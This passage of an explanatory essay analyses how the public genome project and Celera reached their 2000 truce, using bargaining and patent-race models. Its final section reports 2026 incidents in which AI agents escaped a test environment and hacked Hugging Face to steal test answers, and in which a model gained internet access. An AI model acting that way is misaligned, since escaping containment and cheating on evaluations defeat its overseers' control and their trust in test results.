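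Collins believed that Venter would take part only if the talks were confidential. Venter had some reason to insist on this, because the Wellcome Trust had given the last confidential letter between the two sides to the press. Secrecy also spared Collins from defending each concession to the directors of his sequencing centres. But he told Sulston that he felt "pretty uneasy" about the secrecy, since he was used to consulting his colleagues at every step.

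These colleagues had produced most of the public sequence. Sulston and others at the Sanger Centre knew only that Collins had stopped giving interviews. They were still following the official plan to keep any June announcement low-key and save the celebration for publication, which they expected in September. They found out about the talks in early June. As late as 22 June, a spokesman for the Wellcome Trust told Wade, "We haven't seen any terms of a truce."

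Patrinos admits that the Trust felt betrayed. It had paid for about a third of the sequence, so it had reason to be offended that two Americans had settled the matter without it. Patrinos also suspects that the Trust's staff kept trying to sabotage the announcement until the last moment, but he offers no example. He disliked what he calls their "socialist attitudes". Sulston remembers that the Trust's official line on the day was to be "cheerful and nice".

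The secret timetable also surprised the people who had to prepare the data. In Tech Brew's *The Human Genome Project’s legacy is still yielding new advances*, David Haussler, who was working on the public sequence in Santa Cruz, recalls that the news came "like a thunderbolt" about a month before the ceremony. The public project had what he describes as a "pile of DNA" fragments and no assembled genome to present. The truce made at least one person, the graduate student Jim Kent, work faster. He worked day and night for four weeks to write 20,000 lines of code that could put the pieces in order, and iced his wrists to keep going.

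### An announcement that nobody was ready to make

According to Sulston, the organisers picked 26 June because Clinton and Blair both happened to be free. Patrinos says that some details, including what Blair would say, were still unsettled hours before the event.

The public project had promised a draft covering 90 per cent of the genome. Jane Rogers, who managed human sequencing at the Sanger Centre, told journalists in London that morning that the project's clones covered 97 per cent of the genome (*Who has finished what?*, Genome Biology, 2000). By her figures, the laboratories had sequenced only 87 per cent, and only 24 per cent met the standard for finished sequence. Collins's figure in Washington, 85 per cent of the mapped DNA, is about 82 per cent of the whole genome. The draft therefore met its target only if one counted DNA that the laboratories had mapped but not yet sequenced.

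A CNN reporter in London asked why they had not finished the sequence before announcing it. Mike Dexter, the director of the Wellcome Trust, replied that they had always promised a draft by 2000. Collins told the White House audience that the draft was "ahead of schedule". It was ahead of the target he had set in 1998, but a few days behind the revised target of spring 2000.

Celera's genome was harder to judge, because no outsider had seen it. Sulston calls the company's data "invisible but known to be thin". TIME described Celera as far ahead, since it had put its letters in order while the public project knew the order of only 53 per cent. Wade also considered Celera's version more advanced, but noted that it relied on public data that might have been essential. Scientists could not settle the question until Venter released the data.

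At the briefing, a reporter asked Venter how Celera would make money from public data. He replied that he hoped it would not, because "Celera has independently sequenced the genome". This was misleading, since the company was using the public sequence to build its own. Collins, who spoke next, agreed with Venter that scientists would need the genomes of other species to understand the human one, but did not mention the public data. A few months earlier, someone on the public side would probably have corrected Venter by the end of the day.

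In London, the Sanger Centre's scientists went to Downing Street to watch the ceremony by video link. Blair praised the Wellcome Trust and the "imaginative work of Celera and Dr. Craig Venter". He greeted Fred Sanger, the biochemist the centre is named after, but did not mention the centre. Sulston writes that he and his colleagues were "a bit outraged".

Sulston is just as hard on his own side. He says that nobody was ready to announce anything, and that the public scientists put together what they had and called it done, as he had long accused Celera of doing. "Yes, we were just a bunch of phonies!" he writes, and he blames Washington politics for trapping them.

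Yet he also remembers thinking that day that the event had worked. People were talking much less about the race and more about what the genome might mean, and anyone could use the public sequence, though it was incomplete. The speeches partly support him. Collins said he was happy that "the only race we are talking about is the human race", and he, Clinton, Blair and Venter all discussed medicine and the misuse of genetic information.

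Reporters at the White House briefing asked 11 questions. Most were about the truce, the patents, Celera's business or the differences between the two projects, and only the last question was about what the research would do for patients.

### Both sides kept sequencing

The truce set no limit on the pace of the work. Clinton promised a virtually error-free human genome within three years. To produce it, the public laboratories still had to fill gaps in 28,000 clones, which Rogers expected to take another two or three years.

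The two sides were also moving on to other animals. Venter told the briefing that Celera would finish the mouse genome by the end of the year. Collins said the public project had begun work on the rat, the zebrafish and a different strain of mouse, and called the two efforts "complementary".

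## What happened after the truce

Collins and Venter had agreed to publish at the same time, and most people expected both papers to appear in *Science*. Less than six months after the White House ceremony, the public project sent its paper to another journal because *Science* was letting Celera restrict access to the company's data.

### A genome paper without the usual data

Because no journal can print three billion letters, *Science* and its British rival *Nature* required anyone who published a genome to deposit the sequence in GenBank or a partner database, where readers could check it and use it freely. Celera had done this for the fruit fly, but it wanted to keep the human genome data on its own website and forbid users to pass them on.

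Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, argued that Celera's website counted as a public database and that a company could protect its investment. He cited earlier papers by companies that had held back some data, but Sulston points out that none came from a genomics company. The sequence data in a genome paper are the finding itself, rather than support for it as in most papers. In a memo now in NHGRI's archive, Eric Lander asked the journal's editors whether an author could make readers sign a contract before they saw the results.

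Under the final terms, an academic who agreed online not to redistribute the data could download a million letters a week. At that rate, copying Celera's 2.91 billion letters would take 56 years. Anyone who wanted more needed a signed guarantee from a senior member of their institution. Smaglik (2000) reported in *Nature* that privately funded scientists had to promise not to commercialise their results, so a company that wanted to develop products from the sequence would have to pay.

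A million letters was enough for someone studying one gene, but a scientist looking for patterns across the whole genome needed all of it at once. Free databases such as Ensembl could not include Celera's sequence. Ewan Birney of the European Bioinformatics Institute called the deal "bad for bioinformatics, but palatable for single gene biology". The public sequencing laboratories feared that Celera might sue them if they even looked at the data.

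Bruce Alberts, the president of the US National Academy of Sciences, at first supported the deal because it might encourage other companies to release their data. This was the best argument for it, since a restricted sequence is more useful to science than a secret one. But Alberts soon decided that the terms for private scientists were unworkable. Harold Varmus, who had advised *Science* on the deal, worried that academics would now also ask to publish without releasing all their data.

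The public laboratories had agreed in September, at a meeting near Paris, to move to *Nature* if *Science* conceded too much. The Sanger Centre wanted to switch at once. The American leaders were just as unhappy with *Science*, but they did not want to appear to criticise American industry, so they waited for the exact wording. When it arrived they rejected it, and the paper went to *Nature* on 7 December 2000.

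According to Russo's *Data-Sharing Forum Attracts a Crowd*, Kennedy later called the arrangement "an aberration" but would not rule out repeating it. In April 2002 *Science* made another exception, for the Swiss company Syngenta's rice genome. Kennedy then told *Genome Biology* (2002) that he could not envision "another likely exception".

### The papers of February 2001

The truce had divided the credit before anyone could judge who deserved it. In October 2000 the American Society of Human Genetics gave the two sides a joint award for sequencing the human genome, although only Celera and its subscribers had seen the company's data. When Jane Rogers of the Sanger Centre asked Collins whether he found this unethical, he replied, "Jane, there are no ethics in this."

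Both journals published in the same week as planned, but the two sides argued over the date. The public side was ready to publish in early February when it learned of a three-week delay. The publisher of *Science* was holding its annual meeting in the middle of the month, and Venter was organising a symposium on the genome there. *Nature*'s embargo would have stopped the public scientists from describing their own results at the meeting, so Sulston suspected the delay was a deliberate attempt to undermine them. The journals settled on a joint press announcement on Monday 12 February. The day before, the *Observer* published an interview with Venter, *Science* declared the embargo broken, and both journals released their papers early.

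The two teams agreed on the main biological surprise, that humans have only about 26,000 to 40,000 genes. They also exchanged papers before publication, which gave the public scientists their first detailed look at Celera's work. Sulston had expected Celera's genome to be better than his own side's, because Celera had all of the public data as well as its own, but he found it better in some respects and worse in others.

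Sulston did not expect Collins to say this at the joint press conference in Washington, so others said it. Lander briefed American reporters in advance, and one of them taped it and gave the tape to Venter. In London, Sulston and his colleague Richard Durbin told science correspondents that the whole-genome shotgun method had not worked as claimed. Venter dismissed the criticism as sour grapes. Progress Educational Trust's *And the winner is* described the exchange as "my genome's better than your genome".

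The promise to stop criticising each other in public lasted less than eight months. But the quarrel had changed since the spring of 2000, because both sides had published their methods, so other scientists could check their claims.

### Did Celera need the public data?

The two sides disagreed about how much of the data in Celera's genome was Celera's. According to the Sanger Institute's *Comparison of draft human sequence versions from the public and private domain*, Celera's machines had read the genome 5.1 times over and the public laboratories' machines 7.5 times, so about 60 per cent of the data was public. Celera counted the public data as covering the genome only 2.9 times, which made 64 per cent of the total its own.

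The difference came from the 550-letter segments into which Celera had cut the public sequence. In March 2002, Waterston, Lander and Sulston argued in *On the sequencing of the human genome* that these segments were little like real reads. Random reads at twofold coverage miss about 14 per cent of the letters (e^(−2)), and many of their overlaps are too short for a computer to detect. Celera's segments had no gaps between them, and each overlapped the next by half, or 275 letters. A program could therefore reassemble much of the public sequence just as it had been.

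To test this, they cut up the finished sequence of chromosome 22 in the same way and ran it through an assembly program. Half the letters ended up in unbroken stretches of at least 421,000 letters. With random reads, the equivalent figure was 11,000 letters at fivefold coverage and about 2,000 at twofold.

Waterston and colleagues also noted that Celera had used public sequence to fill remaining gaps and public maps to place the pieces on chromosomes. Celera had made a second assembly by first sorting its reads according to the public map, and it based all its biological analysis on that assembly. It had not published any assembly of its own data alone. Celera's paper therefore provided neither an independent genome nor a real test of the whole-genome shotgun method, although its critics accepted that the method might work.

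The debate took place in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), where Celera's scientists replied in April with *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome* (Myers, Sutton and colleagues). The paper pointed out that Celera had cut up 677,708 separate fragments rather than an ordered genome. Even if the program had restored each one perfectly, their order would still have been unknown. Celera got that order from its 27 million reads, taken in pairs from the two ends of longer pieces of DNA.

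They also thought chromosome 22 was too easy a test. It makes up about 1 per cent of the genome, so it contains far fewer copies of each repeat, and its sequence was already finished. But most of the public data were rough, with error rates of up to 4 per cent near the ends of fragments, so Celera's program had to accept overlaps that matched only 94 per cent. This made it easier to confuse one repeat with another.

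When Celera's scientists repeated the experiment with exact matching, chromosome 22 reassembled even better than in the original test, with half of its letters in stretches of at least 2.5 million letters. That length fell to 256,000 when they allowed 94 per cent matches, and to 20,400 when they mixed in the rest of the public data. For the public data as a whole, it was 6,800.

The last figure weakens the public side's case less than it seems to. Most of the public data consisted of fragments of 6,000 to 8,000 letters before Celera cut them up, so a good deal of this local structure seems to have survived. But the program produced three times as many pieces as there had been fragments. The public data probably helped with short stretches of sequence, while their order over long distances came mostly from Celera's paired reads.

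Phil Green, who had written the program that the public laboratories used to assemble their clones, sided with Waterston and his co-authors in a separate commentary. He had stayed out of the public project to keep his independence, but he had argued against using the whole-genome shotgun method on human DNA in 1997. The two sides continued the argument in PNAS in 2003.

The obvious way to settle it was to assemble Celera's reads without the public sequence. Celera had done this in December 2001, before the first PNAS paper appeared, but its scientists did not publish the result until February 2004, in *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies*. They still used some public data, in the form of 104,000 pairs of reads from the ends of large clones. They compared the new assembly and the earlier ones with the public reference sequence of 2003:

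| Assembly | Half of the letters are in unbroken stretches of at least | Share of matching letters in a consistent order |
|---|---|---|
| Celera's whole-genome assembly, using public data | 53,000 letters | 80% |
| Celera's assembly sorted by the public map | 98,000 letters | 79% |
| The public draft | 110,000 letters | 73% |
| Celera's own reads, assembled in December 2001 | 23,000 letters | 96% |

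Sulston had concluded from Celera's 2001 paper that without the public project there would have been "no draft genome at all". The new assembly shows he was wrong, at least about what Celera could do by the end of that year. But the new assembly's unbroken stretches were less than half as long as those in either assembly Celera had published. Since the software had improved by then, the public data must have contributed a lot to the earlier assemblies.

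In 1998, Venter had expected fewer than 5,000 unbroken stretches at tenfold coverage, and Maynard Olson had predicted more than 100,000 pieces, too many to place on the chromosomes. With about half the planned coverage, Celera got more than 200,000 unbroken stretches, so Olson was closer on the number of gaps. But the paired reads linked these stretches into larger groups, 330 of which contained 99 per cent of the sequence, so the pieces were much easier to place than Olson had feared.

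Venter told Holding (2004), in *Celera defends human sequence*, that he hoped the 2004 paper would end "all this whining". By then he had been gone from Celera for two years.

### How long the lead was worth money

Venter left in early 2002, as Celera was turning from selling data to developing drugs and diagnostic tests. The Gray Sheet's *Celera Product Development Will Be Emphasized Following Venter’s Exit* says he decided to step down. Pollack (2005), in *Celera to Quit Selling Genome Information*, says the company ousted him.

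At its peak, Celera's database had about 25 companies and 200 academic institutions as subscribers. A single academic paid thousands of dollars, and a large drug company paid millions a year. Celera's revenue reached $121 million in the year to June 2002, but three years later it expected $29 million to $32 million, mainly because subscriptions had expired.

Celera's revenue probably lagged behind changes in the value of its data. Pihl-Carey reported that the company had five-year subscription agreements, including one with a unit of Novartis, so some customers were committed to paying even as the free sequence caught up. Drug Discovery & Development (July 2003) described a comparison in which scientists at the biotech company Tularik and at a research institute funded by Novartis found the public sequence better for identifying drug targets.

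Celera tried to repeat its early success, this time with the mouse genome. In July 2001 it announced fivefold coverage, while a public consortium that included three companies had recently reached threefold. Some laboratories paid for access to Celera's data but said they were looking forward to the free finished version. Celera could again add the free data to its own and so stay ahead until the public version was finished.

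In April 2005 Celera announced that it would close the subscription service and give GenBank 30 billion letters of human, mouse and rat DNA. Three assembled genomes would total only about 9 billion letters, so the gift must have included many of the individual reads. Celera's scientists had already submitted three human assemblies to GenBank by February 2004. The company kept some newer data that it was using to develop diagnostic tests.

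Collins called the release a "wonderfully generous contribution". Venter also welcomed it, as a good precedent for companies whose genome data had "little or no commercial value". According to Progress Educational Trust's *Celera to stop charging for genome data*, Collins said the unpleasant race now seemed "a distant memory".

Celera wanted three to five years of exclusivity in the failed talks of December 1999, but its exclusivity on the genes it sequenced first lasted only up to two years, until the public laboratories sequenced them too. The subscription business lasted longer, but Celera was still losing money in 2005. Its revenue in its best year was about a seventh of the $855 million it raised from investors in 2000.

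### What the restrictions cost other researchers

Celera's temporary hold on some genes let economists measure how such restrictions affect later research. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared genes Celera sequenced first with genes the public project sequenced first. Williams measured how much published research linked each gene to a trait or disease, and whether a diagnostic test based on the gene was available.

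Celera's genes might have attracted less research even without restrictions, because the public laboratories might have reached the most interesting genes first. Williams therefore also followed the same genes over time to see what happened when they became public. Across the methods, Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent. The genes did not fully catch up once they were public, perhaps because scientists had by then committed to others.

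This estimate compares what happened with Celera's genes to what would have happened if they had been public from the start. It does not measure whether science would have been better off without Celera, because some of those genes would then have had no published sequence until the public laboratories sequenced them.

*How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Bhaven Sampat and Williams, 2019) found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later research or products, even though patents last for up to 20 years. Sampat and Williams compared genes in patent applications that the US patent office had granted with genes in applications it had rejected. More promising genes might be more likely to get patents, so they also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others. Applicants have little control over which examiner they get, so whether a gene was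 patented depended partly on luck.

Both results can be true because Celera protected its sequence mainly through contracts. A published patent application reveals the gene, so scientists can start work on it, and patent holders rarely sue academic laboratories. Celera's users had to accept its terms before they saw the sequence, and could not share it afterwards. Neither study directly tested whether this explains the difference. The mere prospect of a patent may also discourage researchers, but comparing genes in successful and rejected applications would miss this effect because it would apply to both.

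If the explanation is right, the public scientists worried too much about patents in general but were right to object to Celera's access terms. The June truce left Celera to set those terms, and *Science* then accepted them.

### Finishing the genome

In the same issue of *Nature* as the public draft, Olson warned that repeated announcements of success would discourage the people still finishing the sequence, who had to come to work and "do what they read in the newspapers has already been done". Sulston was confident that the Sanger Centre and the Wellcome Trust would see the work through. The public project declared the genome finished in April 2003.

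Sulston also argues that Celera made little or no difference to that date. His centre finished its original sixth of the genome by May 2001, a year early, and he thinks the other large centres would have kept pace. The early finish is good evidence about his own centre, but the rest of his argument is a guess.

The finished sequence still lacked the most repetitive regions. Nurk, Koren and colleagues filled them in with *The complete sequence of a human genome* (2022). Their co-authors included Gene Myers, who had written Celera's assembly software; Mike Hunkapiller, who had recruited Venter; and Richard Durbin, who had briefed reporters against Celera's method in 2001.

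## Which mechanisms ended the conflict

Collins and Venter reached a truce mainly because they stopped negotiating over control of the data and settled only the question of credit. But Collins had tried to arrange something almost as modest, simultaneous publication, in January and February 2000, and Venter did not return his calls. Something else must have changed by May, most likely that the quarrel had become more damaging and that Ari Patrinos was helping to resolve it.

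The truce let both sides share the credit and reduced their hostility for some months. It did not slow the sequencing or settle the dispute over control of the data.

### What was different in the spring of 2000

The talks failed in December 1999 and the next ones succeeded, so a condition that already existed in December cannot by itself explain the success, though it may have helped.

| Possible cause | December 1999 | May and June 2000 |
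|---|---|---|
| Open release of the public data | In force, with about half the genome covered | In force, with more than 80 per cent covered |
| Celera's need for academic customers | Celera already planned to sell data and software | Unchanged |
| Political pressure | The US and British governments were discussing a statement | Clinton had told his science adviser to "fix it" |
| Celera's share price | Rising | Far below its peak |
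| Trusted broker | None | Patrinos |
| Secrecy | Private talks with four negotiators on each side | Three people, who told almost nobody |
| Shared credit | On offer, but only as part of a merger of the data | On offer separately |
| Movable finish line | "Draft" had no agreed meaning, but neither side had one to show | Both sides could plausibly declare a draft |
| Control of the data | The main subject of the talks | Dropped |

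Open release was four years old by then, so it can't explain the timing, but its effect grew as the public laboratories released more data. On 14 March the White House said GenBank held close to 2 billion letters, about 63 per cent of the genome. In December Celera had wanted the public laboratories to stop releasing data once there was enough for a complete draft. By June they had released most of a draft, so Celera had much less to gain from a promise to stop.

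Open release also made compromise harder, because the public project could hardly give it up. Patrinos told Maxson and Cook-Deegan that the policy was the one thing that set the project apart from a company, and that if the project had not adopted it in 1996, it would have invented it when Celera appeared.

Wade suggested that Celera accepted a tie because it wanted to sell its data and software to university scientists, who might resent a company that claimed to have beaten them. This would explain why Celera settled even though it expected to have a complete genome many months before the public project. But Celera had the same reason to compromise in December, when Tony White took a hard line.

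### Pressure on the two men

Political pressure fits the timing better, since Clinton's note probably came shortly before Collins called Patrinos. But it does much less to explain Venter's behavior, because he did not work for the government.

The fall in Celera's shares might explain Venter's change of mind, but the timing fits only partly. Sulston remembers a price of about $40 in the autumn of 1999, so the shares were rising rapidly when White was negotiating in December. The price collapsed in March and early April, but the meeting with Ruth Kirschstein also broke down in March. According to The Washington Times (2000), the price then doubled in two days to reach $140 on 6 April, a month before the first meeting at Patrinos's house. Even in June it was about three times what Sulston remembers from the autumn.

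The fall did not force Celera to settle, though it may have mattered to Venter personally. If he hoped the truce would please investors, he was disappointed. Pihl-Carey reported that the shares fell 10 per cent to $114 on the day of the joint announcement. Investors had expected the news for some time, so the drop is weak evidence of what they thought of the truce.

### A broker, a secret and a smaller agenda

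The December meeting had no neutral mediator, and Norton Zinder and Kirschstein, who arranged the March meeting, each belonged to one side. If Zinder was right that Venter offered the same deal in March as in June, then the June talks succeeded mainly because of Patrinos, but Kirschstein's office denied Zinder's claim. A good mediator was also not enough by himself, since Patrinos had failed in 1998 even though Collins and Venter already trusted him.

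In 2000 the two men kept their talks secret from their own colleagues as well as the press. Venter later called the truce a "moment of pragmatism" that angered his team at Celera, according to Bio-IT World's *Craig Venter on Genomics’ Past and Precision Medicine’s Future* (2023). The Wellcome Trust felt betrayed too. Either group might have blocked the agreement if it had been given a say.

But secrecy could only work for an agreement that needed nobody else's consent. Collins could appear beside Venter without asking the Trust, but he could not have promised that the Sanger Centre would stop releasing data. Venter could not have given up exclusive commercial rights without White's consent. Once Collins and Venter dropped the data from the agenda, they could settle the rest by themselves.

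This explanation fits more of the episodes than any other candidate. Four earlier attempts involved access to human data, and all failed: the Department of Energy's 1998 deal, the early 1999 draft agreement, the plan for a view-only section of GenBank, and the December talks. The agreement that succeeded left data access out. When access came up again in Celera's negotiations with *Science*, the two sides fell out within six months of the ceremony.

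### How to divide a first place

Credit for being first is hard to share. When states fight over something they cannot divide, they may be unable to compromise. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of the dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War. In principle the candidates could have taken turns, but this would have broken too many conventions. Fearon thinks very few disputes are indivisible by nature, because the parties can usually pay each other, take turns or trade one issue for another.

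The genome teams could trade because they valued things differently. Patrinos told NHGRI that money never mattered much to the public scientists, who feared losing "prominence, and glory, and publications". Sharing the credit therefore gave them something they badly wanted without costing Celera any revenue.

The vagueness of the word "draft" also helped, because each side could announce a different achievement on the same day and its supporters could keep believing that it had won. Salon's *The great gene race* (2000) declared that evening that "the upstart really won". At the press conference after the ceremony, the teams sat on opposite sides of the stage. Venter mentioned his team's stock options, and Collins had a colleague announce that the public database received 500,000 hits a day.

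This flexibility was of little use in December 1999, when the public draft covered only half the genome and Celera had been sequencing human DNA for about four months. By the spring, the finish line could move by a few weeks without looking absurd. According to JCVI, the research institute he founded, Venter has said that the date of the ceremony "was dictated by when Celera finished the first assembly in its computer". Sulston says the organisers chose a day when Clinton and Blair were both free. Both accounts can be true if Celera's progress set the approximate date and the leaders' diaries set the day. Neither account has anyone waiting for the public project to reach its 90 per cent target.

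### A bargaining example

Suppose that one side must choose between a tie and continuing the fight. It thinks it will win with probability p. Winning is worth V, losing is worth L, and carrying on the conflict costs c whatever the result. It accepts a tie worth T if

T > pV + (1 − p)L − c

Suppose, purely for illustration, that V = 10, L = 0, T = 6 and p = 0.7. If c = 0.5, fighting on is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.5 = 6.5, which is more than the 6 from a tie, so the side refuses the tie. If c = 2, fighting on is worth 5, so the side accepts. It switches to accepting the tie once c exceeds 1.

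Most of the possible causes of the truce correspond to a change in one of these quantities. Each row below changes one number from the first case:

| Change | What it might represent | Value of fighting on | Value of a tie | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | December 1999 | 6.5 | 6 | No |
| c rises to 2 | The president and investors lose patience | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| p falls to 0.6 | The rival turns out to be closer to finishing | 5.5 | 6 | Yes |
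| V falls to 9 | A clear victory would offend academic customers | 5.8 | 6 | Yes |
| L falls to −5 | Congress might punish a public project that lost | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| T rises to 7 | The tie comes with a White House ceremony | 6.5 | 7 | Yes |

A tie worth 6 to each side adds up to 12, more than the 10 a single winner would get. The total can be higher because a president can add prestige as well as divide it. If the two sides only split the original prize, T would be 5, and even a side with c = 2 would have no reason to prefer the tie.

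If both sides put their own chance of winning at 0.7, at least one is wrong. Fearon shows how such optimism can prevent a settlement. Two parties can divide $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it. If both believe the odds are even, each expects to gain $30 by fighting (0.5 × 100 − 20), so both would prefer any division that gives each more than $30. If each is certain of winning, each expects to gain $80 by fighting, and no division of $100 can give both that much.

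Fighting hurts both sides, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer. Fearon gives two main reasons why they may fail to reach it. Each side has private information about its strength and a reason to exaggerate it, and neither can trust the other to keep to the deal later. Saying that Celera was greedy or that both sides wanted to win is therefore not enough to explain the conflict.

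Private information was a problem for the genome teams. Celera could inspect the public project's data, but the public scientists couldn't inspect Celera's. In its statement on the failed talks in March, the Sanger Institute said the public project had sequenced more than twice as many letters as Celera. A week later, the BBC's *Newsnight* introduced Venter as "leagues ahead", and Sulston replied that the public programme was winning. But the public scientists knew what the sequencing machines could produce, and by April they had worked out that the two sides were "running neck and neck".

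It is less clear that Celera lost confidence. In June it still expected to finish its assembly well before the public project, so a rise in c or T is a better explanation for Venter's decision than a fall in p.

The June agreement also required less trust than the merger discussed in December, which would have required both sides to keep promises about access for years. In June, they agreed to attend a ceremony and publish at the same time, and each could easily see whether the other had done so. They kept those commitments but broke their open-ended promise to stop public criticism.

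The conflict harmed the two sides through insults, political trouble and lost goodwill. The expense of sequencing was not part of that harm because, unlike fighting a war, sequencing the genome was something both sides wanted to do. A truce could therefore remove all of the harm without giving either side a reason to sequence more slowly.

### Why neither side dropped out

A race can also end when the trailing side gives up, as Venter suggested in May 1998 that the public project should do. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows when a competitor would do this.

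In their simplest model, two firms pay a constant cost while they do research, and a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience. The patent is valuable enough to reward one firm, but if both started and kept going until one succeeded, each would expect to lose money. One firm starts slightly earlier, so it will be the first to gain enough experience to make continuing worthwhile even against a rival. After that, it will not quit. The second firm foresees this and drops out immediately, however small the gap, even though it might have made the discovery first by luck.

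The result changes if the follower can overtake the leader. This can happen when the research has several stages, because the follower may complete an early stage first. It can also happen when firms see each other's progress only after a delay, because the follower then has time to catch up before the leader responds. Firms then compete hard while they are nearly level, and one drops out only if the other gets far ahead.

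The genome race was closer to this second case. The work had stages, with a draft before a finished sequence, and the public project responded to Celera by making a draft its immediate goal. Celera's progress was hidden, and it could not fall far behind because it could download the public project's latest work every day. Open release therefore probably helped keep the race close, which is when competition is fiercest in the model.

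Unlike the firms in the model, the public laboratories also did not need to make a profit. A trailing company might have quit to save money, but the public project would continue as long as Congress and the Wellcome Trust funded it.

The theory explains why the race was intense better than it explains why it ended. The firms in this model can compete or drop out, but they cannot agree to a tie. Their research also creates no shared danger. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds one to this kind of model in order to study AI.

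### Was the race ending anyway?

By the time of the truce, there may have been little of the race left to stop. BioCentury's *No love letters lost* (2000) described the initial sequencing as in its "last days" on 13 March. By 6 April, Celera had only to put its data in order, which CNNfn (2000) reported would take several months. Collins called Patrinos only after that, and later told reporters that, with both projects going so well, it had seemed "absolutely the right moment to sit down together", according to the White House.

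But the two sides did not become friendlier as they neared the end. BioCentury wrote that a collision was probably inevitable at this stage, because both sides urgently wanted credit and there was money to be made. According to Salon, Venter called Collins's behaviour "despicable" only weeks before the ceremony. In 2004, long after both sides had published, the scientists were still arguing over Celera's use of the public data.

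Without a truce, the announcements would probably have caused another fight. Wade thought Celera could have claimed victory alone. The public project could then have attacked Celera's genome for its gaps and its use of public data, and declared its own victory perhaps as late as 2003. The truce prevented this for the summer and autumn of 2000 but did not settle the scientific argument.

The objection is much stronger when applied to the pace of the work. By June it was too late to combine the sequencing, so merging the data would have saved neither side much effort. That made it easier to drop the data from the agenda, so the best explanation for the truce depends partly on the race being nearly over. Nobody managed to make peace over the human genome in 1998 or 1999, when an agreement could still have changed how fast the two sides worked or who did what. The fruit fly agreement came early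 enough to divide the work, but Gerald Rubin did not want to race.

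## Attempts by AI companies to slow down together

Nobody asked Collins or Venter to sequence more slowly, but in 2026 employees and chief executives of competing AI companies called for a slower pace in their own field and wanted the US government to help arrange it. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their training that year, but the rivals' joint actions looked more like the genome truce.

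### The employees' letter

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a locked test environment. They had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. A week later employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", where "frontier" means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

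The signers warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that models could then improve faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for controlling the pace. They wanted the option to slow down later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan, "They don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

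OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous, according to the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day as *Pacing the Frontier*.

The letter had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, according to the programmer Willison. Mowshowitz's commentary *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, which strongly supports the letter, compares an early count of signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn. It estimates that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Although these are small minorities, the letter's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive,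 Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Elon Musk's AI company was notably absent.

### Whether one company can stop alone

The signers wrote that every company faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Experts likewise told Nolan that a company that slows down alone falls behind less careful rivals. The companies therefore want rules that bind all of them at once, and a neutral party to check that they comply.

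Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would do better if both slowed down. But AI companies may have a reason to hold back that prisoners lack, because a disaster caused by racing could ruin the winner too.

Fudenberg and Koh study this with a model of two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. A firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's improves. Whenever the better AI gets ahead of safety research, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

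Suppose two firms' profits each grow by 10 per cent a year if both race, and by 5 per cent if both keep pace with safety research. If racing also carries a constant yearly risk of disaster, both firms do better by holding back once that risk exceeds the 5 per cent of extra growth they would give up. One firm may still be tempted to race alone, because it would gain on its rival as well as grow faster.

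Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome, meaning the only one in which neither firm would gain by changing its behaviour. When the risk is high, holding back is stable and racing is not. In between, either can be stable, so the outcome depends heavily on what each firm expects the other to do. A public promise could change behaviour in this middle range even if nobody enforced it.

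The employees' argument therefore depends on how large the companies think the risk is. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems behave as people intend), puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 per cent, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Spread evenly, 10 per cent over a decade is about 1 per cent a year. Most people would be horrified by that risk, but in the example above it is far too low to make a firm that cares only about profit slow down. Lesser disasters could also ruin a company, which raises the yearly risk it faces, and executives who care about more than profit would slow down sooner.

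The model also assumes that the firms can see each other's progress. If they can hide new capabilities for a time, holding back is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. AI companies do hide new capabilities. For example, one of the AI models that broke into Hugging Face was a research system OpenAI had never released.

### OpenAI's pauses and Amodei's first plan

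Altman said the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause training its own models. He may have been referring to a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI announced that pause on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after one of them gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it said it now trained such models without live internet access and could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

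A company can stop alone, at least for a week or two. But OpenAI paused in response to its own failures and could restart once it had fixed them. Waiting for safety research to catch up has no obvious end, and would give rivals much longer to get ahead.

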